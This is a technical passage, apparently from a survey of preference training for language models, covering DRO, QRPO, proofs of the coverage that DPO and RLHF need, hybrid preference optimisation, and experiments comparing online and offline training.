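(2/β) × the largest value, over all y, of |error in V(x)| × |1 − π(y | x) / μ(y | x)|.

The last factor contains the coverage ratio. If the learned policy makes some response 100 times as likely as the behaviour policy did, the bound multiplies the error in V by 99. A small error in V for one prompt can therefore matter a great deal when coverage is poor.

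A 2024 paper compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored answers, using T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. With the language model PaLM 2 as judge, DRO won 63.4% of comparisons for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger one. Tuning β for KTO but not for DRO favoured KTO, but DRO used the full scores, while KTO received only a good or bad label, depending on whether the score was above the batch average.

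DRO is less simple than DPO because it seems to need a separate network for V. When the policy and V shared one network, the win rate against the starting model fell from 76.6% to 55.5%. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few tasks and no very large models.

### Quantile rewards

In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) found a way to calculate Z(x) exactly. Estimating it from samples is impractical for typical rewards because a few rare, high-reward responses dominate the sum. They calculate that with β = 0.1 and normally distributed rewards, a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

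Their method, QRPO, replaces each reward with its quantile, q, which is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. The sum then has a simple value:

Z = β × (exp(1/β) − 1).

QRPO otherwise uses DRO's squared loss, with q as the reward. It needs no value network because β log Z is a known constant. With β = 0.1, the target probability for a response better than all the reference policy's own is 10 times its probability under the reference policy. The target is 3.7 times that probability for a response at the 90th percentile, and about one-fifteenth of it for a median response.

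No target ratio can exceed roughly 1/β, so the reference policy covers the ideal policy well unless β is very small. Matrenok and colleagues compare the ideal policy to best-of-n sampling with n = 1/β + 1. They also argue that fixed targets should reduce the drift towards unrated responses that can occur when a method only widens the gap between the two responses in a pair.

Before training with QRPO, the developer must sample between 1 and 20 new responses per prompt from the reference policy and score them with a reward model or a set of tests. Training is then fully offline.

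Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method, using the same range of settings. The table shows how often the best models' answers beat a standard set of answers on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, after correcting for length. SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for response length.

| Starting model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 50.6% |
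| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

QRPO was clearly better with Llama and about equal with Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO reached 32.7%, DPO 30.2% and the starting model 20.9%. Preference pairs discard the size of such a reward, so scores should help most on this kind of task. The experiments included no online method, and they left out KTO because an earlier comparison had found it weaker than DPO and SimPO.

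The best source of training data for QRPO depended on β. With β = 0.1, QRPO did better on responses written by the reference policy, given enough of them to estimate the quantiles well. With β = 0.003, it did better on a fixed dataset from a stronger model, and this combination gave the highest reward overall. Matrenok and colleagues still doubt that this low-β combination would give stable results in a large training pipeline, because the prompts and responses there would differ too much from the data.

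## The coverage that preference training needs, as proved in 2024

DPO and RLHF use the same preference pairs and optimize the same objective, but they need different amounts of coverage. In 2024, Song and colleagues proved that DPO has no performance guarantee without global coverage, which means that the data must cover every policy that training could return. Online RLHF needs coverage only of policies close to the reference policy, if its reward model's scores are bounded.

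The proofs use the following setting:

- A whole response counts as one action, and raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.
- The reference policy π₀ wrote the responses in the dataset, so the coverage ratio is π(y | x) / π₀(y | x).
- The true reward, r*, always lies between −R and R.
- A policy's value, J(π), is its average true reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀). The ideal policy, π*, has the highest value.

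If π₀ gives some response a probability of zero, the global coverage constant C is infinite, because some policy always gives that response.

### Two policies with the same loss

A case with three possible responses to one prompt contains most of the argument. The reference policy never gives the response y₃.

| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ideal | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
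| Leaky | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

Let β = 1, and suppose raters prefer y₁ to y₂ 60% of the time. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, log(π/π₀). The ideal policy's implicit rewards are log 1.2 = 0.18 and log 0.8 = −0.22. The leaky policy's are log 0.12 = −2.12 and log 0.08 = −2.53. The difference is 0.41 in both cases, so the two policies have the same loss on every pair in the dataset, and more comparisons of y₁ and y₂ can't separate them.

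But the policies have very different values. The leaky policy produces y₃ 90% of the time, and nobody has judged y₃. The reference policy never produces y₃, so the leaky policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite and its J is minus infinity.

Xu, Fu and colleagues had already published a similar example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). Their dataset contains a single comparison, in which y₁ beat y₂. The DPO loss is then log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the probabilities of y₁ and y₂, and it reaches its minimum whenever b is zero and a is positive. DPO could therefore return probabilities of (0.1, 0, 0.9) for y₁, y₂ and y₃. RLHF would return (1, 0, 0). It can't give y₃ any probability because its solution multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor that depends on the reward, and y₃'s reference probability is zero. More generally, Xu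 and colleagues proved that every policy RLHF can return also minimises DPO's loss, but that DPO's loss has other minimisers that RLHF can't return.

In their October 2026 review, Zeng and colleagues repeat the example in a slightly more general form, in which DPO may return (α, 0, 1 − α) for any α between 0 and 1. They conclude that developers should not use DPO when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly.

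Song and colleagues thought such examples were unfair to DPO in two ways. If y₁ always beats y₂, the Bradley-Terry model implies an infinite difference in reward, which contradicts the assumption that rewards are bounded. The examples also let DPO's implicit rewards be arbitrarily wrong. The leaky policy in the table avoids the first problem because the raters disagree, but it still has the second.

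### The stronger assumption about fit

To make their negative result more convincing, Song and colleagues assumed that DPO learns the rewards unusually well. They required that

average of ( β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x) − r*(x, y) )² ≤ ε,

over responses y drawn from the reference policy. Here Z(x) is the constant from the DPO derivation, fixed at its value for the true reward. The condition is stricter than anything preference data can ensure, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

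The assumption excludes the leaky policy. Its implicit rewards for y₁ and y₂ are both too low by log 10, or about 2.3, so its average squared error is 5.3, which is more than a small ε allows.

Any ε above zero still allows the policy to put some probability on y₃. If we lower both of the ideal policy's implicit rewards by √ε, the average squared error is exactly ε, and the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ shrink by a factor of exp(−√ε/β). With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, they fall from 0.6 and 0.4 to about 0.543 and 0.362. Probabilities sum to 1, so the remaining 9.5% goes to y₃. With β = 0.1 and the same ε, 63% goes to y₃. In both cases, the divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity.

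Their first main result is that if global coverage fails, some policy fits the rewards to within ε on the reference policy's responses and still has an unboundedly bad value. They proved a similar result for IPO, assuming that training minimises its loss exactly with unlimited data. IPO's loss also fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of y₁ and y₂, so it allows any amount of probability on y₃. They conjecture that other offline methods based on comparisons have the same weakness.

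The result shows that such a policy exists, but a network trained by small updates from the reference policy might never reach it. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that less extreme versions occur. They trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses to each, using preference comparisons that covered only some of the responses. In one case, DPO raised the probability of a response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. Their reward model also overrated some responses outside the data, but PPO's KL penalty kept the probability of those responses low.

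Song and colleagues also constructed a case in which moving probability to unseen responses leads to the best response. This requires the model to generalise correctly, which the assumption about fit does not guarantee.

### DPO with global coverage

Song and colleagues' second result for DPO is positive. With global coverage and the same assumption about fit,

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ constant × C × √ε,

where π is the policy that DPO returns. The proof has three steps. Let the error for a response be its true reward minus its implicit reward.

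1. The DPO policy is the best policy for its own implicit rewards. Its shortfall is therefore at most the average of (error for a − error for b), where a comes from the ideal policy and b from the DPO policy.
2. This average is at most the square root of the average squared difference.
3. A given pair (a, b) is at most C² times as likely under these two policies as under two draws from the reference policy. The average squared difference can therefore grow by at most C² when we switch from the reference policy's responses to theirs, and its square root by at most C.

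The third step requires coverage because training controls the error on the reference policy's responses, but performance depends on the error on responses from the ideal and trained policies.

Song and colleagues use a lemma from earlier work to bound the squared error in reward differences by a quantity that shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of comparisons. The bound on the shortfall then scales as C/√N, so the number of comparisons needed for a given guarantee grows as C². If C rises from 10 to 1,000, the same guarantee needs 10,000 times as many comparisons.

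### Why RLHF needs less coverage

For RLHF, Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores always lie between −R′ and R′, and that step 3 finds the best policy for those scores. As in the DPO derivation, that policy satisfies

log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) = score/β − log Z(x),

where Z(x) now uses the learned scores. The first term on the right is at most R′/β. The second can add at most another R′/β, because Z(x) is an average of exp(score/β) over the reference policy's responses. Averaging over the trained policy's responses gives

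KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ 2R′/β.

For example, with R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the trained policy stays within 20 *nats* of the reference policy. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

The proof for DPO then works for RLHF with a smaller constant. It is enough to have local coverage, which means coverage of the policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β. This set of policies is called a *KL ball*. If C_KL is the largest ratio for any policy in the ball, the shortfall is at most a constant times C_KL × √ε. In the three-response case, every policy that gives y₃ any probability lies outside the ball, because its divergence is infinite. C_KL is therefore at most 2, while the global constant is infinite.

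DPO's loss can only enforce the KL penalty on responses in the dataset, whereas RLHF applies it to responses from the policy being trained. If that policy began producing responses that the reference policy almost never gives, RLHF would sample them and penalise them heavily.

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates this separation but attributes it to online methods' ability to explore high-reward responses that the data don't cover. In the proof, RLHF's advantage comes from staying close to the reference policy. RLHF's new samples bring no new human judgements, and its policy gives zero probability to anything the reference policy never produces, so the proof involves no exploration of the kind the survey describes.

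Even a policy inside the KL ball can have a very large ratio. If the reference policy gives some response a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and a new policy raises that to 10% while shrinking everything else in proportion, the KL divergence is only about 6.6 nats, but the ratio is 10²⁹. Song and colleagues therefore need to assume that C_KL is reasonably small. They don't know whether RLHF needs this kind of coverage, but they conjecture that single-policy coverage, which is enough for Zhan and colleagues' FREEHAND, would not suffice because a KL penalty is too weak to provide pessimism.

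### When no response has zero probability

One objection is that a language model gives every string of tokens nonzero probability, so global coverage always holds for some finite C and the loss is no longer infinite.

Suppose the reference policy gives y₃ a probability of one in a billion. The leaky policy's KL divergence is now

0.90 × log(0.90 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.06 × log 0.12 + 0.04 × log 0.08 ≈ 18 nats.

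The penalty lowers the policy's value by about 18 when β = 1 and by about 0.9 when β = 0.05. The change in average reward also affects the value, by an amount that depends on how good y₃ is. Even a policy that always gave y₃ would have a divergence of only 20.7 nats.

The objection is right about the infinite loss, but the guarantee for DPO is still not much use, because C is now a billion. Ignoring the constant factor, ε would have to be below 10⁻²⁰ to guarantee a shortfall below 0.1, and no realistic dataset would bring the error close to that. A dataset of 100,000 pairs would have only a 0.02% chance of containing y₃.

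Song and colleagues give an example in their appendix that doesn't depend on zero probabilities. The reference policy gives one response a probability of 1/n⁴, and DPO's implicit reward for that response is too high by n. All other implicit rewards are correct. With n = 10, the response appears about once in 10,000 samples, and the average squared error is only 0.01. Yet with β = 0.1, the trained policy puts almost all of its probability on this response. They use the example to prove that the swapped KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses, can also become arbitrarily large.

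For real models, the theorem is best read as a warning that a good average fit on the reference policy's responses is very weak evidence of a good fit on rare ones. The resulting harm depends on how the network generalises to those rare responses.

### What bounded rewards contribute

In the appendix example, DPO overrates a response by 10. A reward model whose scores stay between −1 and 1 couldn't be that far off if the true rewards were in the same range. The separation between DPO and RLHF therefore depends partly on bounded scores, which Song and colleagues assume for RLHF but not for DPO.

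They acknowledge that a reward model could cause the same failure in RLHF by giving y₃ an unlimited score, but consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores during online training. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit, because it is the logarithm of a ratio that can be as large as 1/π₀(y | x).

*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) assumes both global coverage and bounded implicit rewards when it extends its results to DPO. If the implicit reward stayed between −R′ and R′ for every response, the policy could not raise any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(R′/β), and the three-response failure could not occur. However, this limit is difficult to enforce on responses outside the dataset.

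The bound also protects RLHF more weakly when β is small. The derivation above limits the log-ratio for each response, as well as its average, so RLHF can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(2R′/β), which grows very quickly as β falls. The table shows the worst case for R′ = 1, in which the reward model gives y₃ a score of 1 and the other two responses −1, and the reference policy gives y₃ a probability of one in a billion.

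| β | Limit on KL divergence | Largest possible increase | Probability of y₃ after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 nats | 7.4 times | 7.4 in a billion |
| 0.1 | 20 nats | 490 million times | 33% |
| 0.05 | 40 nats | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ times | almost 100% |

With β = 0.1, the leaky policy's KL divergence of 18 nats is below the limit of 20. C_KL is therefore at least 900 million, compared with a billion for global coverage, so the two guarantees are almost the same. RLHF has a clear theoretical advantage when β is large relative to the range of scores, or when the reward model happens to score rare responses sensibly, but very little when β is small and the reward model is badly wrong.

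There is also a gap between the theorem and common practice, because the proof assumes that the reference policy wrote the dataset.

### Hybrid preference optimisation

If DPO's main problem is that nothing limits its divergence from the reference policy, a developer could add a limit directly. Song and colleagues first consider an idealised version that minimises DPO's loss only among policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β. They prove that this version has the same kind of guarantee as RLHF, with C_KL in place of C. The guarantee therefore does not require an explicit reward model, as long as something else controls the divergence.

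Their practical method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), replaces the strict limit with a penalty:

loss = DPO loss on recorded pairs + λ × KL(π ‖ π₀) on new samples.

Each update works as follows:

1. The developer takes a batch of preference pairs and calculates the ordinary DPO loss.
2. The model in training writes two new responses to each prompt.
3. The developer calculates log(π/π₀) for each new response. The update makes a response less likely if this value is higher than for the other response to the same prompt.
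4. The model takes one step that combines both parts, with λ as the weight of the penalty.

HyPO needs no labels for the new responses, no reward model and no value network. In the three-response example, where the reference policy gives y₃ a probability of one in a billion, the leaky policy would produce y₃ in 90% of its samples. The log-ratio would be about 20.6 for y₃ and −2.1 for y₁, so the penalty would lower the probability of y₃ whenever y₃ and y₁ appeared together.

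Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using two sizes of the Pythia language model. They used GPT-4 to judge 600 summaries and repeated each experiment three times.

| Model and method | GPT-4 win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, DPO | 42.2% ± 2.5 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO | 46.4% ± 2.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, DPO | 44.4% ± 0.4 | 69.0 |
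| 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO | 50.5% ± 1.9 | 49.0 |

HyPO reduced the KL divergence by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, although λ was only 0.0001. The improvement in win rate is fairly convincing for the larger model but less so for the smaller one, where it was smaller relative to the variation between runs. When the researchers trained the larger model for five passes through the data, HyPO also limited the growth in divergence that comes with overfitting.

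The chat results are harder to interpret. The researchers fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. They reported win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on MT-Bench, which rates answers out of 10 in two-turn conversations.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0% | 8.10 |
| DPO | 28.4% | 7.75 |
| HyPO | 30.7% | 8.09 |

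HyPO improved on DPO in both tests, but on MT-Bench it only avoided the decline that DPO caused. In the chat experiment, HyPO also had a penalty on the length of the new samples, which DPO did not have, so some of the improvement may come from controlling length. Average scores on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests were almost the same: 65.1 before training, 65.3 with DPO and 65.5 with HyPO.

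HyPO also loses much of the time that DPO saves, because it generates new samples during training. A training run for summaries took 1 to 2 hours with DPO and 4 to 5 with HyPO. A run for chat took 3 hours with DPO and 18 with HyPO. HyPO still needs less memory than PPO, because it doesn't store a reward model or value network.

### How much of the difference coverage explains

HyPO should perform about as well as online RLHF if control of the divergence is the main advantage of online training. On summarisation, its win rate was below the figures that an earlier study with a similar set-up, *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024), reported for PPO. On chat, HyPO was close to REBEL, an online method that trains the policy to predict differences in reward. REBEL scored 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.16 on MT-Bench with the same starting model. Song and colleagues accept that their theory may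 not explain every benefit of online RLHF, and suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, found causes of the gap between RLHF and DPO that are unrelated to coverage. They first assumed unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Under these assumptions, DPO and RLHF perform equally well if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy network can represent the ideal policy. If only the policy network is too limited, RLHF is at least as good as DPO and sometimes strictly better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage because it avoids the flawed reward model.

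They also found that DPO can need more data than a reward model when the true reward depends on only k of d features. In their construction, DPO's estimation error with n samples is at least proportional to d/n, whereas a reward model designed to use few features can achieve an error of roughly k × log(d)/n. If 5 of 1,000 features matter, DPO would need about 29 times as much data to reach the same error, ignoring constant factors.

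*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the coverage paper, proves that online and offline training have the same best policies, whatever the coverage, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and optimisation is perfect. In the version with a reference policy, the network must also be able to represent the best DPO policy. This result is consistent with the 2024 theorem because that theorem limits the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit rewards, and the difference disappears when both methods can use the same rewards.

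Swamy and colleagues think poor control of the divergence contributes to the gap between offline and online methods, but doubt that it explains the whole gap. They note that adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close it, and that SimPO performs well on several benchmarks without any explicit penalty for leaving the reference policy. In their own summarisation experiments, online models did better than offline ones although both were trained with the same DPO loss and the same form of regularisation.

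## Experiments on why fresh samples help, 2024

The coverage proofs show that an offline loss permits bad policies, but training a real network may never produce them. To test this in practice, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the same models online and offline and tested five explanations for the difference in performance.

### A comparison at equal KL divergence

The design resembles the earlier experiments on overoptimisation, in which a large model took the place of human raters:

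1. The researchers took four public sets of preference pairs: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.
2. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the human labels and used it to relabel every pair. From then on, its choices counted as the truth.
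3. They fine-tuned a policy with 770 million parameters on all the responses in the four datasets, both preferred and rejected. This became the reference policy, so it was close to the behaviour policy from the start.
4. The offline runs trained on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and a "proxy" preference model picked the winner. The proxy also had 770 million parameters and had learned from the same relabelled pairs.

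Both kinds of run used the IPO loss, which pushes the gap between the two responses towards a fixed target. Tang and colleagues measured performance as the win rate against a fixed, strong policy on 2,048 training prompts, with the golden model as judge. They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the reference policy.

In both conditions, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. But online training reached a higher peak on all four tasks, and it generally did better at the same divergence. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two tasks.

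The set-up gave offline training some advantages. Its labels came directly from the golden model, whereas the online labels came from an imperfect copy. The researchers also tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths offline, but only one setting online. Poor tuning of the offline runs is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

### Replaying the online data in a different order

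One explanation is that an online run covers a wider range of responses, because the policy's responses change as it trains. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all 128,000 pairs from the online run (4,000 updates of 32 pairs each), along with the proxy model's labels.

Training offline on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because the model starts from the same point and makes the same updates. The researchers confirmed that the training losses matched to within about 0.1% for most of the run. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them again, so the offline model had the same prompts, responses and labels as the online model, but in random order.

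On three of the four tasks, training on the shuffled responses improved little on training on the original offline data. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, it came much closer to online performance. Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage alone cannot explain the gap, and that it also matters whether the responses come from the current version of the model.

Shuffling the data slightly did not change performance, which dropped significantly only when the shuffling was more thorough. Apparently, a model can learn well from responses that a slightly older version of itself wrote.

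### Responses from a stronger policy

Shuffling also moves some of the weak responses from early in the online run to the end of offline training, where they might do harm. If low quality were the problem, a dataset of good responses should help. Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both responses to every prompt, and the golden model labelled the pairs. Offline training on this dataset improved the reference policy only slightly, leaving its win rate far below that of the policy that wrote the data.

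They regard this as a failure of existing theory, which they read as predicting that offline training will improve on the behaviour policy if that policy can produce every possible response. Even with full support, however, a KL penalty also pulls IPO's ideal policy towards the weaker reference policy, so the improvement isn't guaranteed.

A comparison between two strong answers also gives no direct evidence that either is better than what the reference policy would write. Further tests support the idea that the data need to include responses like the model's own. Tang and colleagues built one dataset that paired responses from the reference policy with responses from the online policy after 800 updates, and another that paired the online policy's responses after 800 updates with its responses after 4,000. Training worked better on the first dataset, although the second had better responses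 overall. A large difference in quality within each pair was not enough to help.

### Judging pairs and writing responses

DPO and IPO train the policy as a classifier, since its implicit rewards predict which of two responses is better. The proxy preference model was a more accurate classifier than the offline policies. Its training accuracy was about 70% to 90%, while theirs peaked at about 70%, and it was also more accurate on the online policy's responses. Its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data, which may partly explain why the online runs eventually overoptimised.

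But a policy that classified pairs well did not necessarily generate good responses. On the original pairs, the offline policies reached an accuracy of about 60% to 70%. The online policies stayed slightly below 50% but generated better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy and win rate had little correlation. Tang and colleagues suggest that online policies classify the original pairs poorly because they train on comparisons that change with every update.

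Classification accuracy is therefore a poor measure of progress in offline training. The experiments do not show whether online training benefits from a more accurate judge, because the researchers measured the proxy model's accuracy but did not vary it independently.

### Other losses and larger models

The gap might also come from using a loss that lowers the probability of rejected responses. Tang and colleagues therefore tried a loss that only raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair. Online training still did better on two of the three tasks they report, with little difference on Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, training on the shuffled responses worked about as well as online training. Coverage therefore explains the gap much better when training only imitates preferred responses, and the order of the data seems to matter most when training also lowers the probability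 of rejected ones.

Larger policies did not remove the gap either. The researchers repeated the experiment with models of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and the same proxy model. As the models grew, the gap between ordinary offline and online training shrank slowly, while the gap between training on the shuffled data and online training shrank much faster on two of three tasks. Coverage may therefore explain more of the difference in large models than in the 770-million-parameter models that provided most of the evidence.

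Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they used open datasets in a controlled setting and did not test the most advanced models of the time. Their comparison also does not count the extra computation that online training requires. They do not conclude that offline methods always do worse, because a developer who keeps updating the dataset is in effect training online.

### When offline training is enough

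The difference between Chatbot Arena and the other tasks suggests that the value of fresh samples depends on the problem. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied two conditions that might matter: whether the best responses are already likely under the reference policy, and whether the preference data resemble that policy's responses.

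The first experiments used artificial responses of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100, with an exactly known reward. Fresh samples helped whether the best responses were likely or unlikely under the reference policy, but stale samples did much less harm when the best responses were likely.

They then trained language models with rewards that depended only on length. A reward model had to learn the rule from preference pairs, and they used PPO to optimise its scores. They collected between 64 and 256 responses at a time and used 64 for each update. When they collected 256, the last update in each batch used responses from a policy that was three updates old.

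| Best response | Preference data | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|
| As short as possible | Similar to the reference policy's responses | Better and faster learning |
| As short as possible | 95% cut short, 5% from the reference policy | Better learning, with larger differences in reward-model score |
| Close to the average length | Similar to the reference policy's responses | No significant difference |

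When the best responses are unusually short, an online policy can reach them gradually by writing slightly shorter responses, comparing those with one another, and then writing shorter ones still. When the model already favours the best length, it has little to change. Online versions of DPO followed the same pattern. They did best when the best length was far from the model's usual length, and all methods performed about equally when it was close.

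Generalising is unusually easy in these tasks, since a reward model that has learned to score short text highly can extend the rule to even shorter text. Tajwar and colleagues therefore also tested a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences. Fresher samples again led to higher true rewards with two training methods.

Like Tang and colleagues, they found that training tolerates some delay. On the short-response task, PPO performed about as well with eight updates on each batch of responses as with one. A simpler method, which imitates the best of several responses, improved when it used each batch twice but got worse with heavy reuse. PPO probably tolerates more reuse because it limits the influence of responses whose probability has changed a lot since they were sampled.

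Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that they prove no statistical guarantees and did not study how the quality of the reward model affects the results.

### DPO and PPO on safety and programming

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on larger models and more practical tasks. Their comparison is less controlled because the methods differ in their loss and use of a reward model, as well as in where the responses come from. But it shows what can happen when the reference policy and the preference data are badly matched.

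They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then trained it on preference pairs about safety. They used separate evaluation models to measure the share of safe responses and to score helpfulness relative to an existing safety-trained model.

| Training | Safe responses | Relative helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
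| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses from the dataset | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO on newly generated responses, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on newly generated responses, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on safe responses from the dataset | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses brought the reference policy closer to the data, and DPO's safety rate rose by about 16 percentage points. Training on new responses labelled by a learned reward model raised the safety rate to nearly 100%, though the answers remained much less helpful than PPO's. Data quality also mattered. When the researchers removed pairs in which both responses had the same safety label, DPO reached a safety rate of 95.8% without any new responses, but its helpfulness score fell to −2.86.

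On general dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and offline DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. When DPO trained on new responses, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 36% and DPO's in 28%.

The largest differences were in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, each model generated 1,000 programs per problem and submitted up to 10 of them. A fine-tuned model with 34 billion parameters solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while offline DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none and often wrote meaningless code. DPO trained on newly generated programs solved only 3.2%, even though the labels came from running the programs, so fresh samples were not enough to make DPO work here.

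PPO also had accurate test results for programs that nobody had written before, so each new sample brought new information. PPO lacks this advantage in ordinary preference training.

PPO's results depended heavily on tuning. On the introductory problems of another programming benchmark, APPS, a basic version of PPO reduced the 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. The rate reached 44.4% when Xu and colleagues normalised the learning signal, used larger batches and slowly updated the reference policy towards the trained one. Earlier comparisons that favoured DPO may have used poorly tuned versions of PPO. Xu and colleagues did not study how to train a good reward model, on which both PPO and repeated rounds of DPO depend.

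### How the shuffled-data test fits the proofs

Tang and colleagues' conclusion about coverage does not contradict Song and colleagues' proof that offline training needs broader coverage than RLHF, because the two results concern different kinds of coverage.

The shuffled dataset contains equal amounts of data from 4,000 successive policies, so any response is at least 1/4,000 as likely under the mixture as under any one of those policies. The coverage ratio for the best online policy is therefore at most 4,000, and probably far lower, since neighbouring policies are similar. This means the shuffled data provide single-policy coverage of a good policy. The proofs for DPO and IPO require global coverage, which the shuffled data lack, so the theory doesn't guarantee that offline training on this dataset will succeed.

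The proofs also depend on where the KL penalty applies, and shuffling changes this. In the online run, the IPO loss applies to responses that the model has just written, but in the shuffled run it applies only to responses from other versions of the model. The offline model may diverge from those versions and begin to write responses that none of them wrote, and nothing in the data will correct it. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) similarly attributes the gap to inappropriate regularisation when offline methods use only off-policy data.

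Still, poor control of the KL divergence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Online training did better even when Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal divergence, so the offline policies' problem was more than moving too far from the reference policy. This doesn't rule out the mechanism in the proofs, because two policies can have the same average divergence but differ in which responses contribute to it.

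A more direct test of that mechanism would be to train on the shuffled responses while adding a KL penalty on new samples. If the penalty closed the gap, control of the divergence would be the main cause; otherwise, the order of the data would matter for some other reason.

### Later tests, 2025 and 2026

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how fresh the samples need to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how many updates passed before the model generating responses received the latest weights. In the offline version, all responses came from the starting model. The table shows accuracy on a set of maths problems and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as judge.

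| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9% | not reported |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| DPO, new weights every 5 updates | not reported | 58.5% |
| DPO, new weights after every update | 58.7% | 62.8% |

Periodic refreshes worked about as well as continuous ones, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that slight shuffling does no harm. A developer can therefore generate responses in large parallel batches and keep most of the benefit of online training. In the chat experiments, however, training was too unstable with 100 updates between refreshes. Lanchantin and colleagues also used only one starting model. Their scoring drew on more information than Tang and colleagues' proxy, because an answer checker scored the maths and a separately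 trained model scored the chat responses.

Swamy and colleagues dispute the idea that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. If a reward model was trained on the old comparisons, its labels for new responses can't contain new information about what people prefer. They also doubt that additional samples simply make optimisation easier, because nearly tripling the number of prompts with fresh responses in a summarisation experiment hardly changed the win rate.

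They propose instead that judging is easier to learn than writing. The reward model first learns a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and online training only has to find a policy that scores well under that rule, whereas offline training has to learn the more complicated policy directly. In support, they found that a much smaller reward model was nearly as good at choosing the best of several summaries as one the size of the policy.

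The theory predicts that online training will lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and another round of online training improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point. They also tried a reward that measured word overlap with a human-written summary, which a judge can't calculate without that summary. With this reward, online training brought no improvement.

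Coverage could also explain the two-word result, because short responses are much easier to cover. The word-overlap result is harder to explain this way. But the argument about information can't explain the shuffled-data test, in which both runs had identical responses and labels but performed differently.

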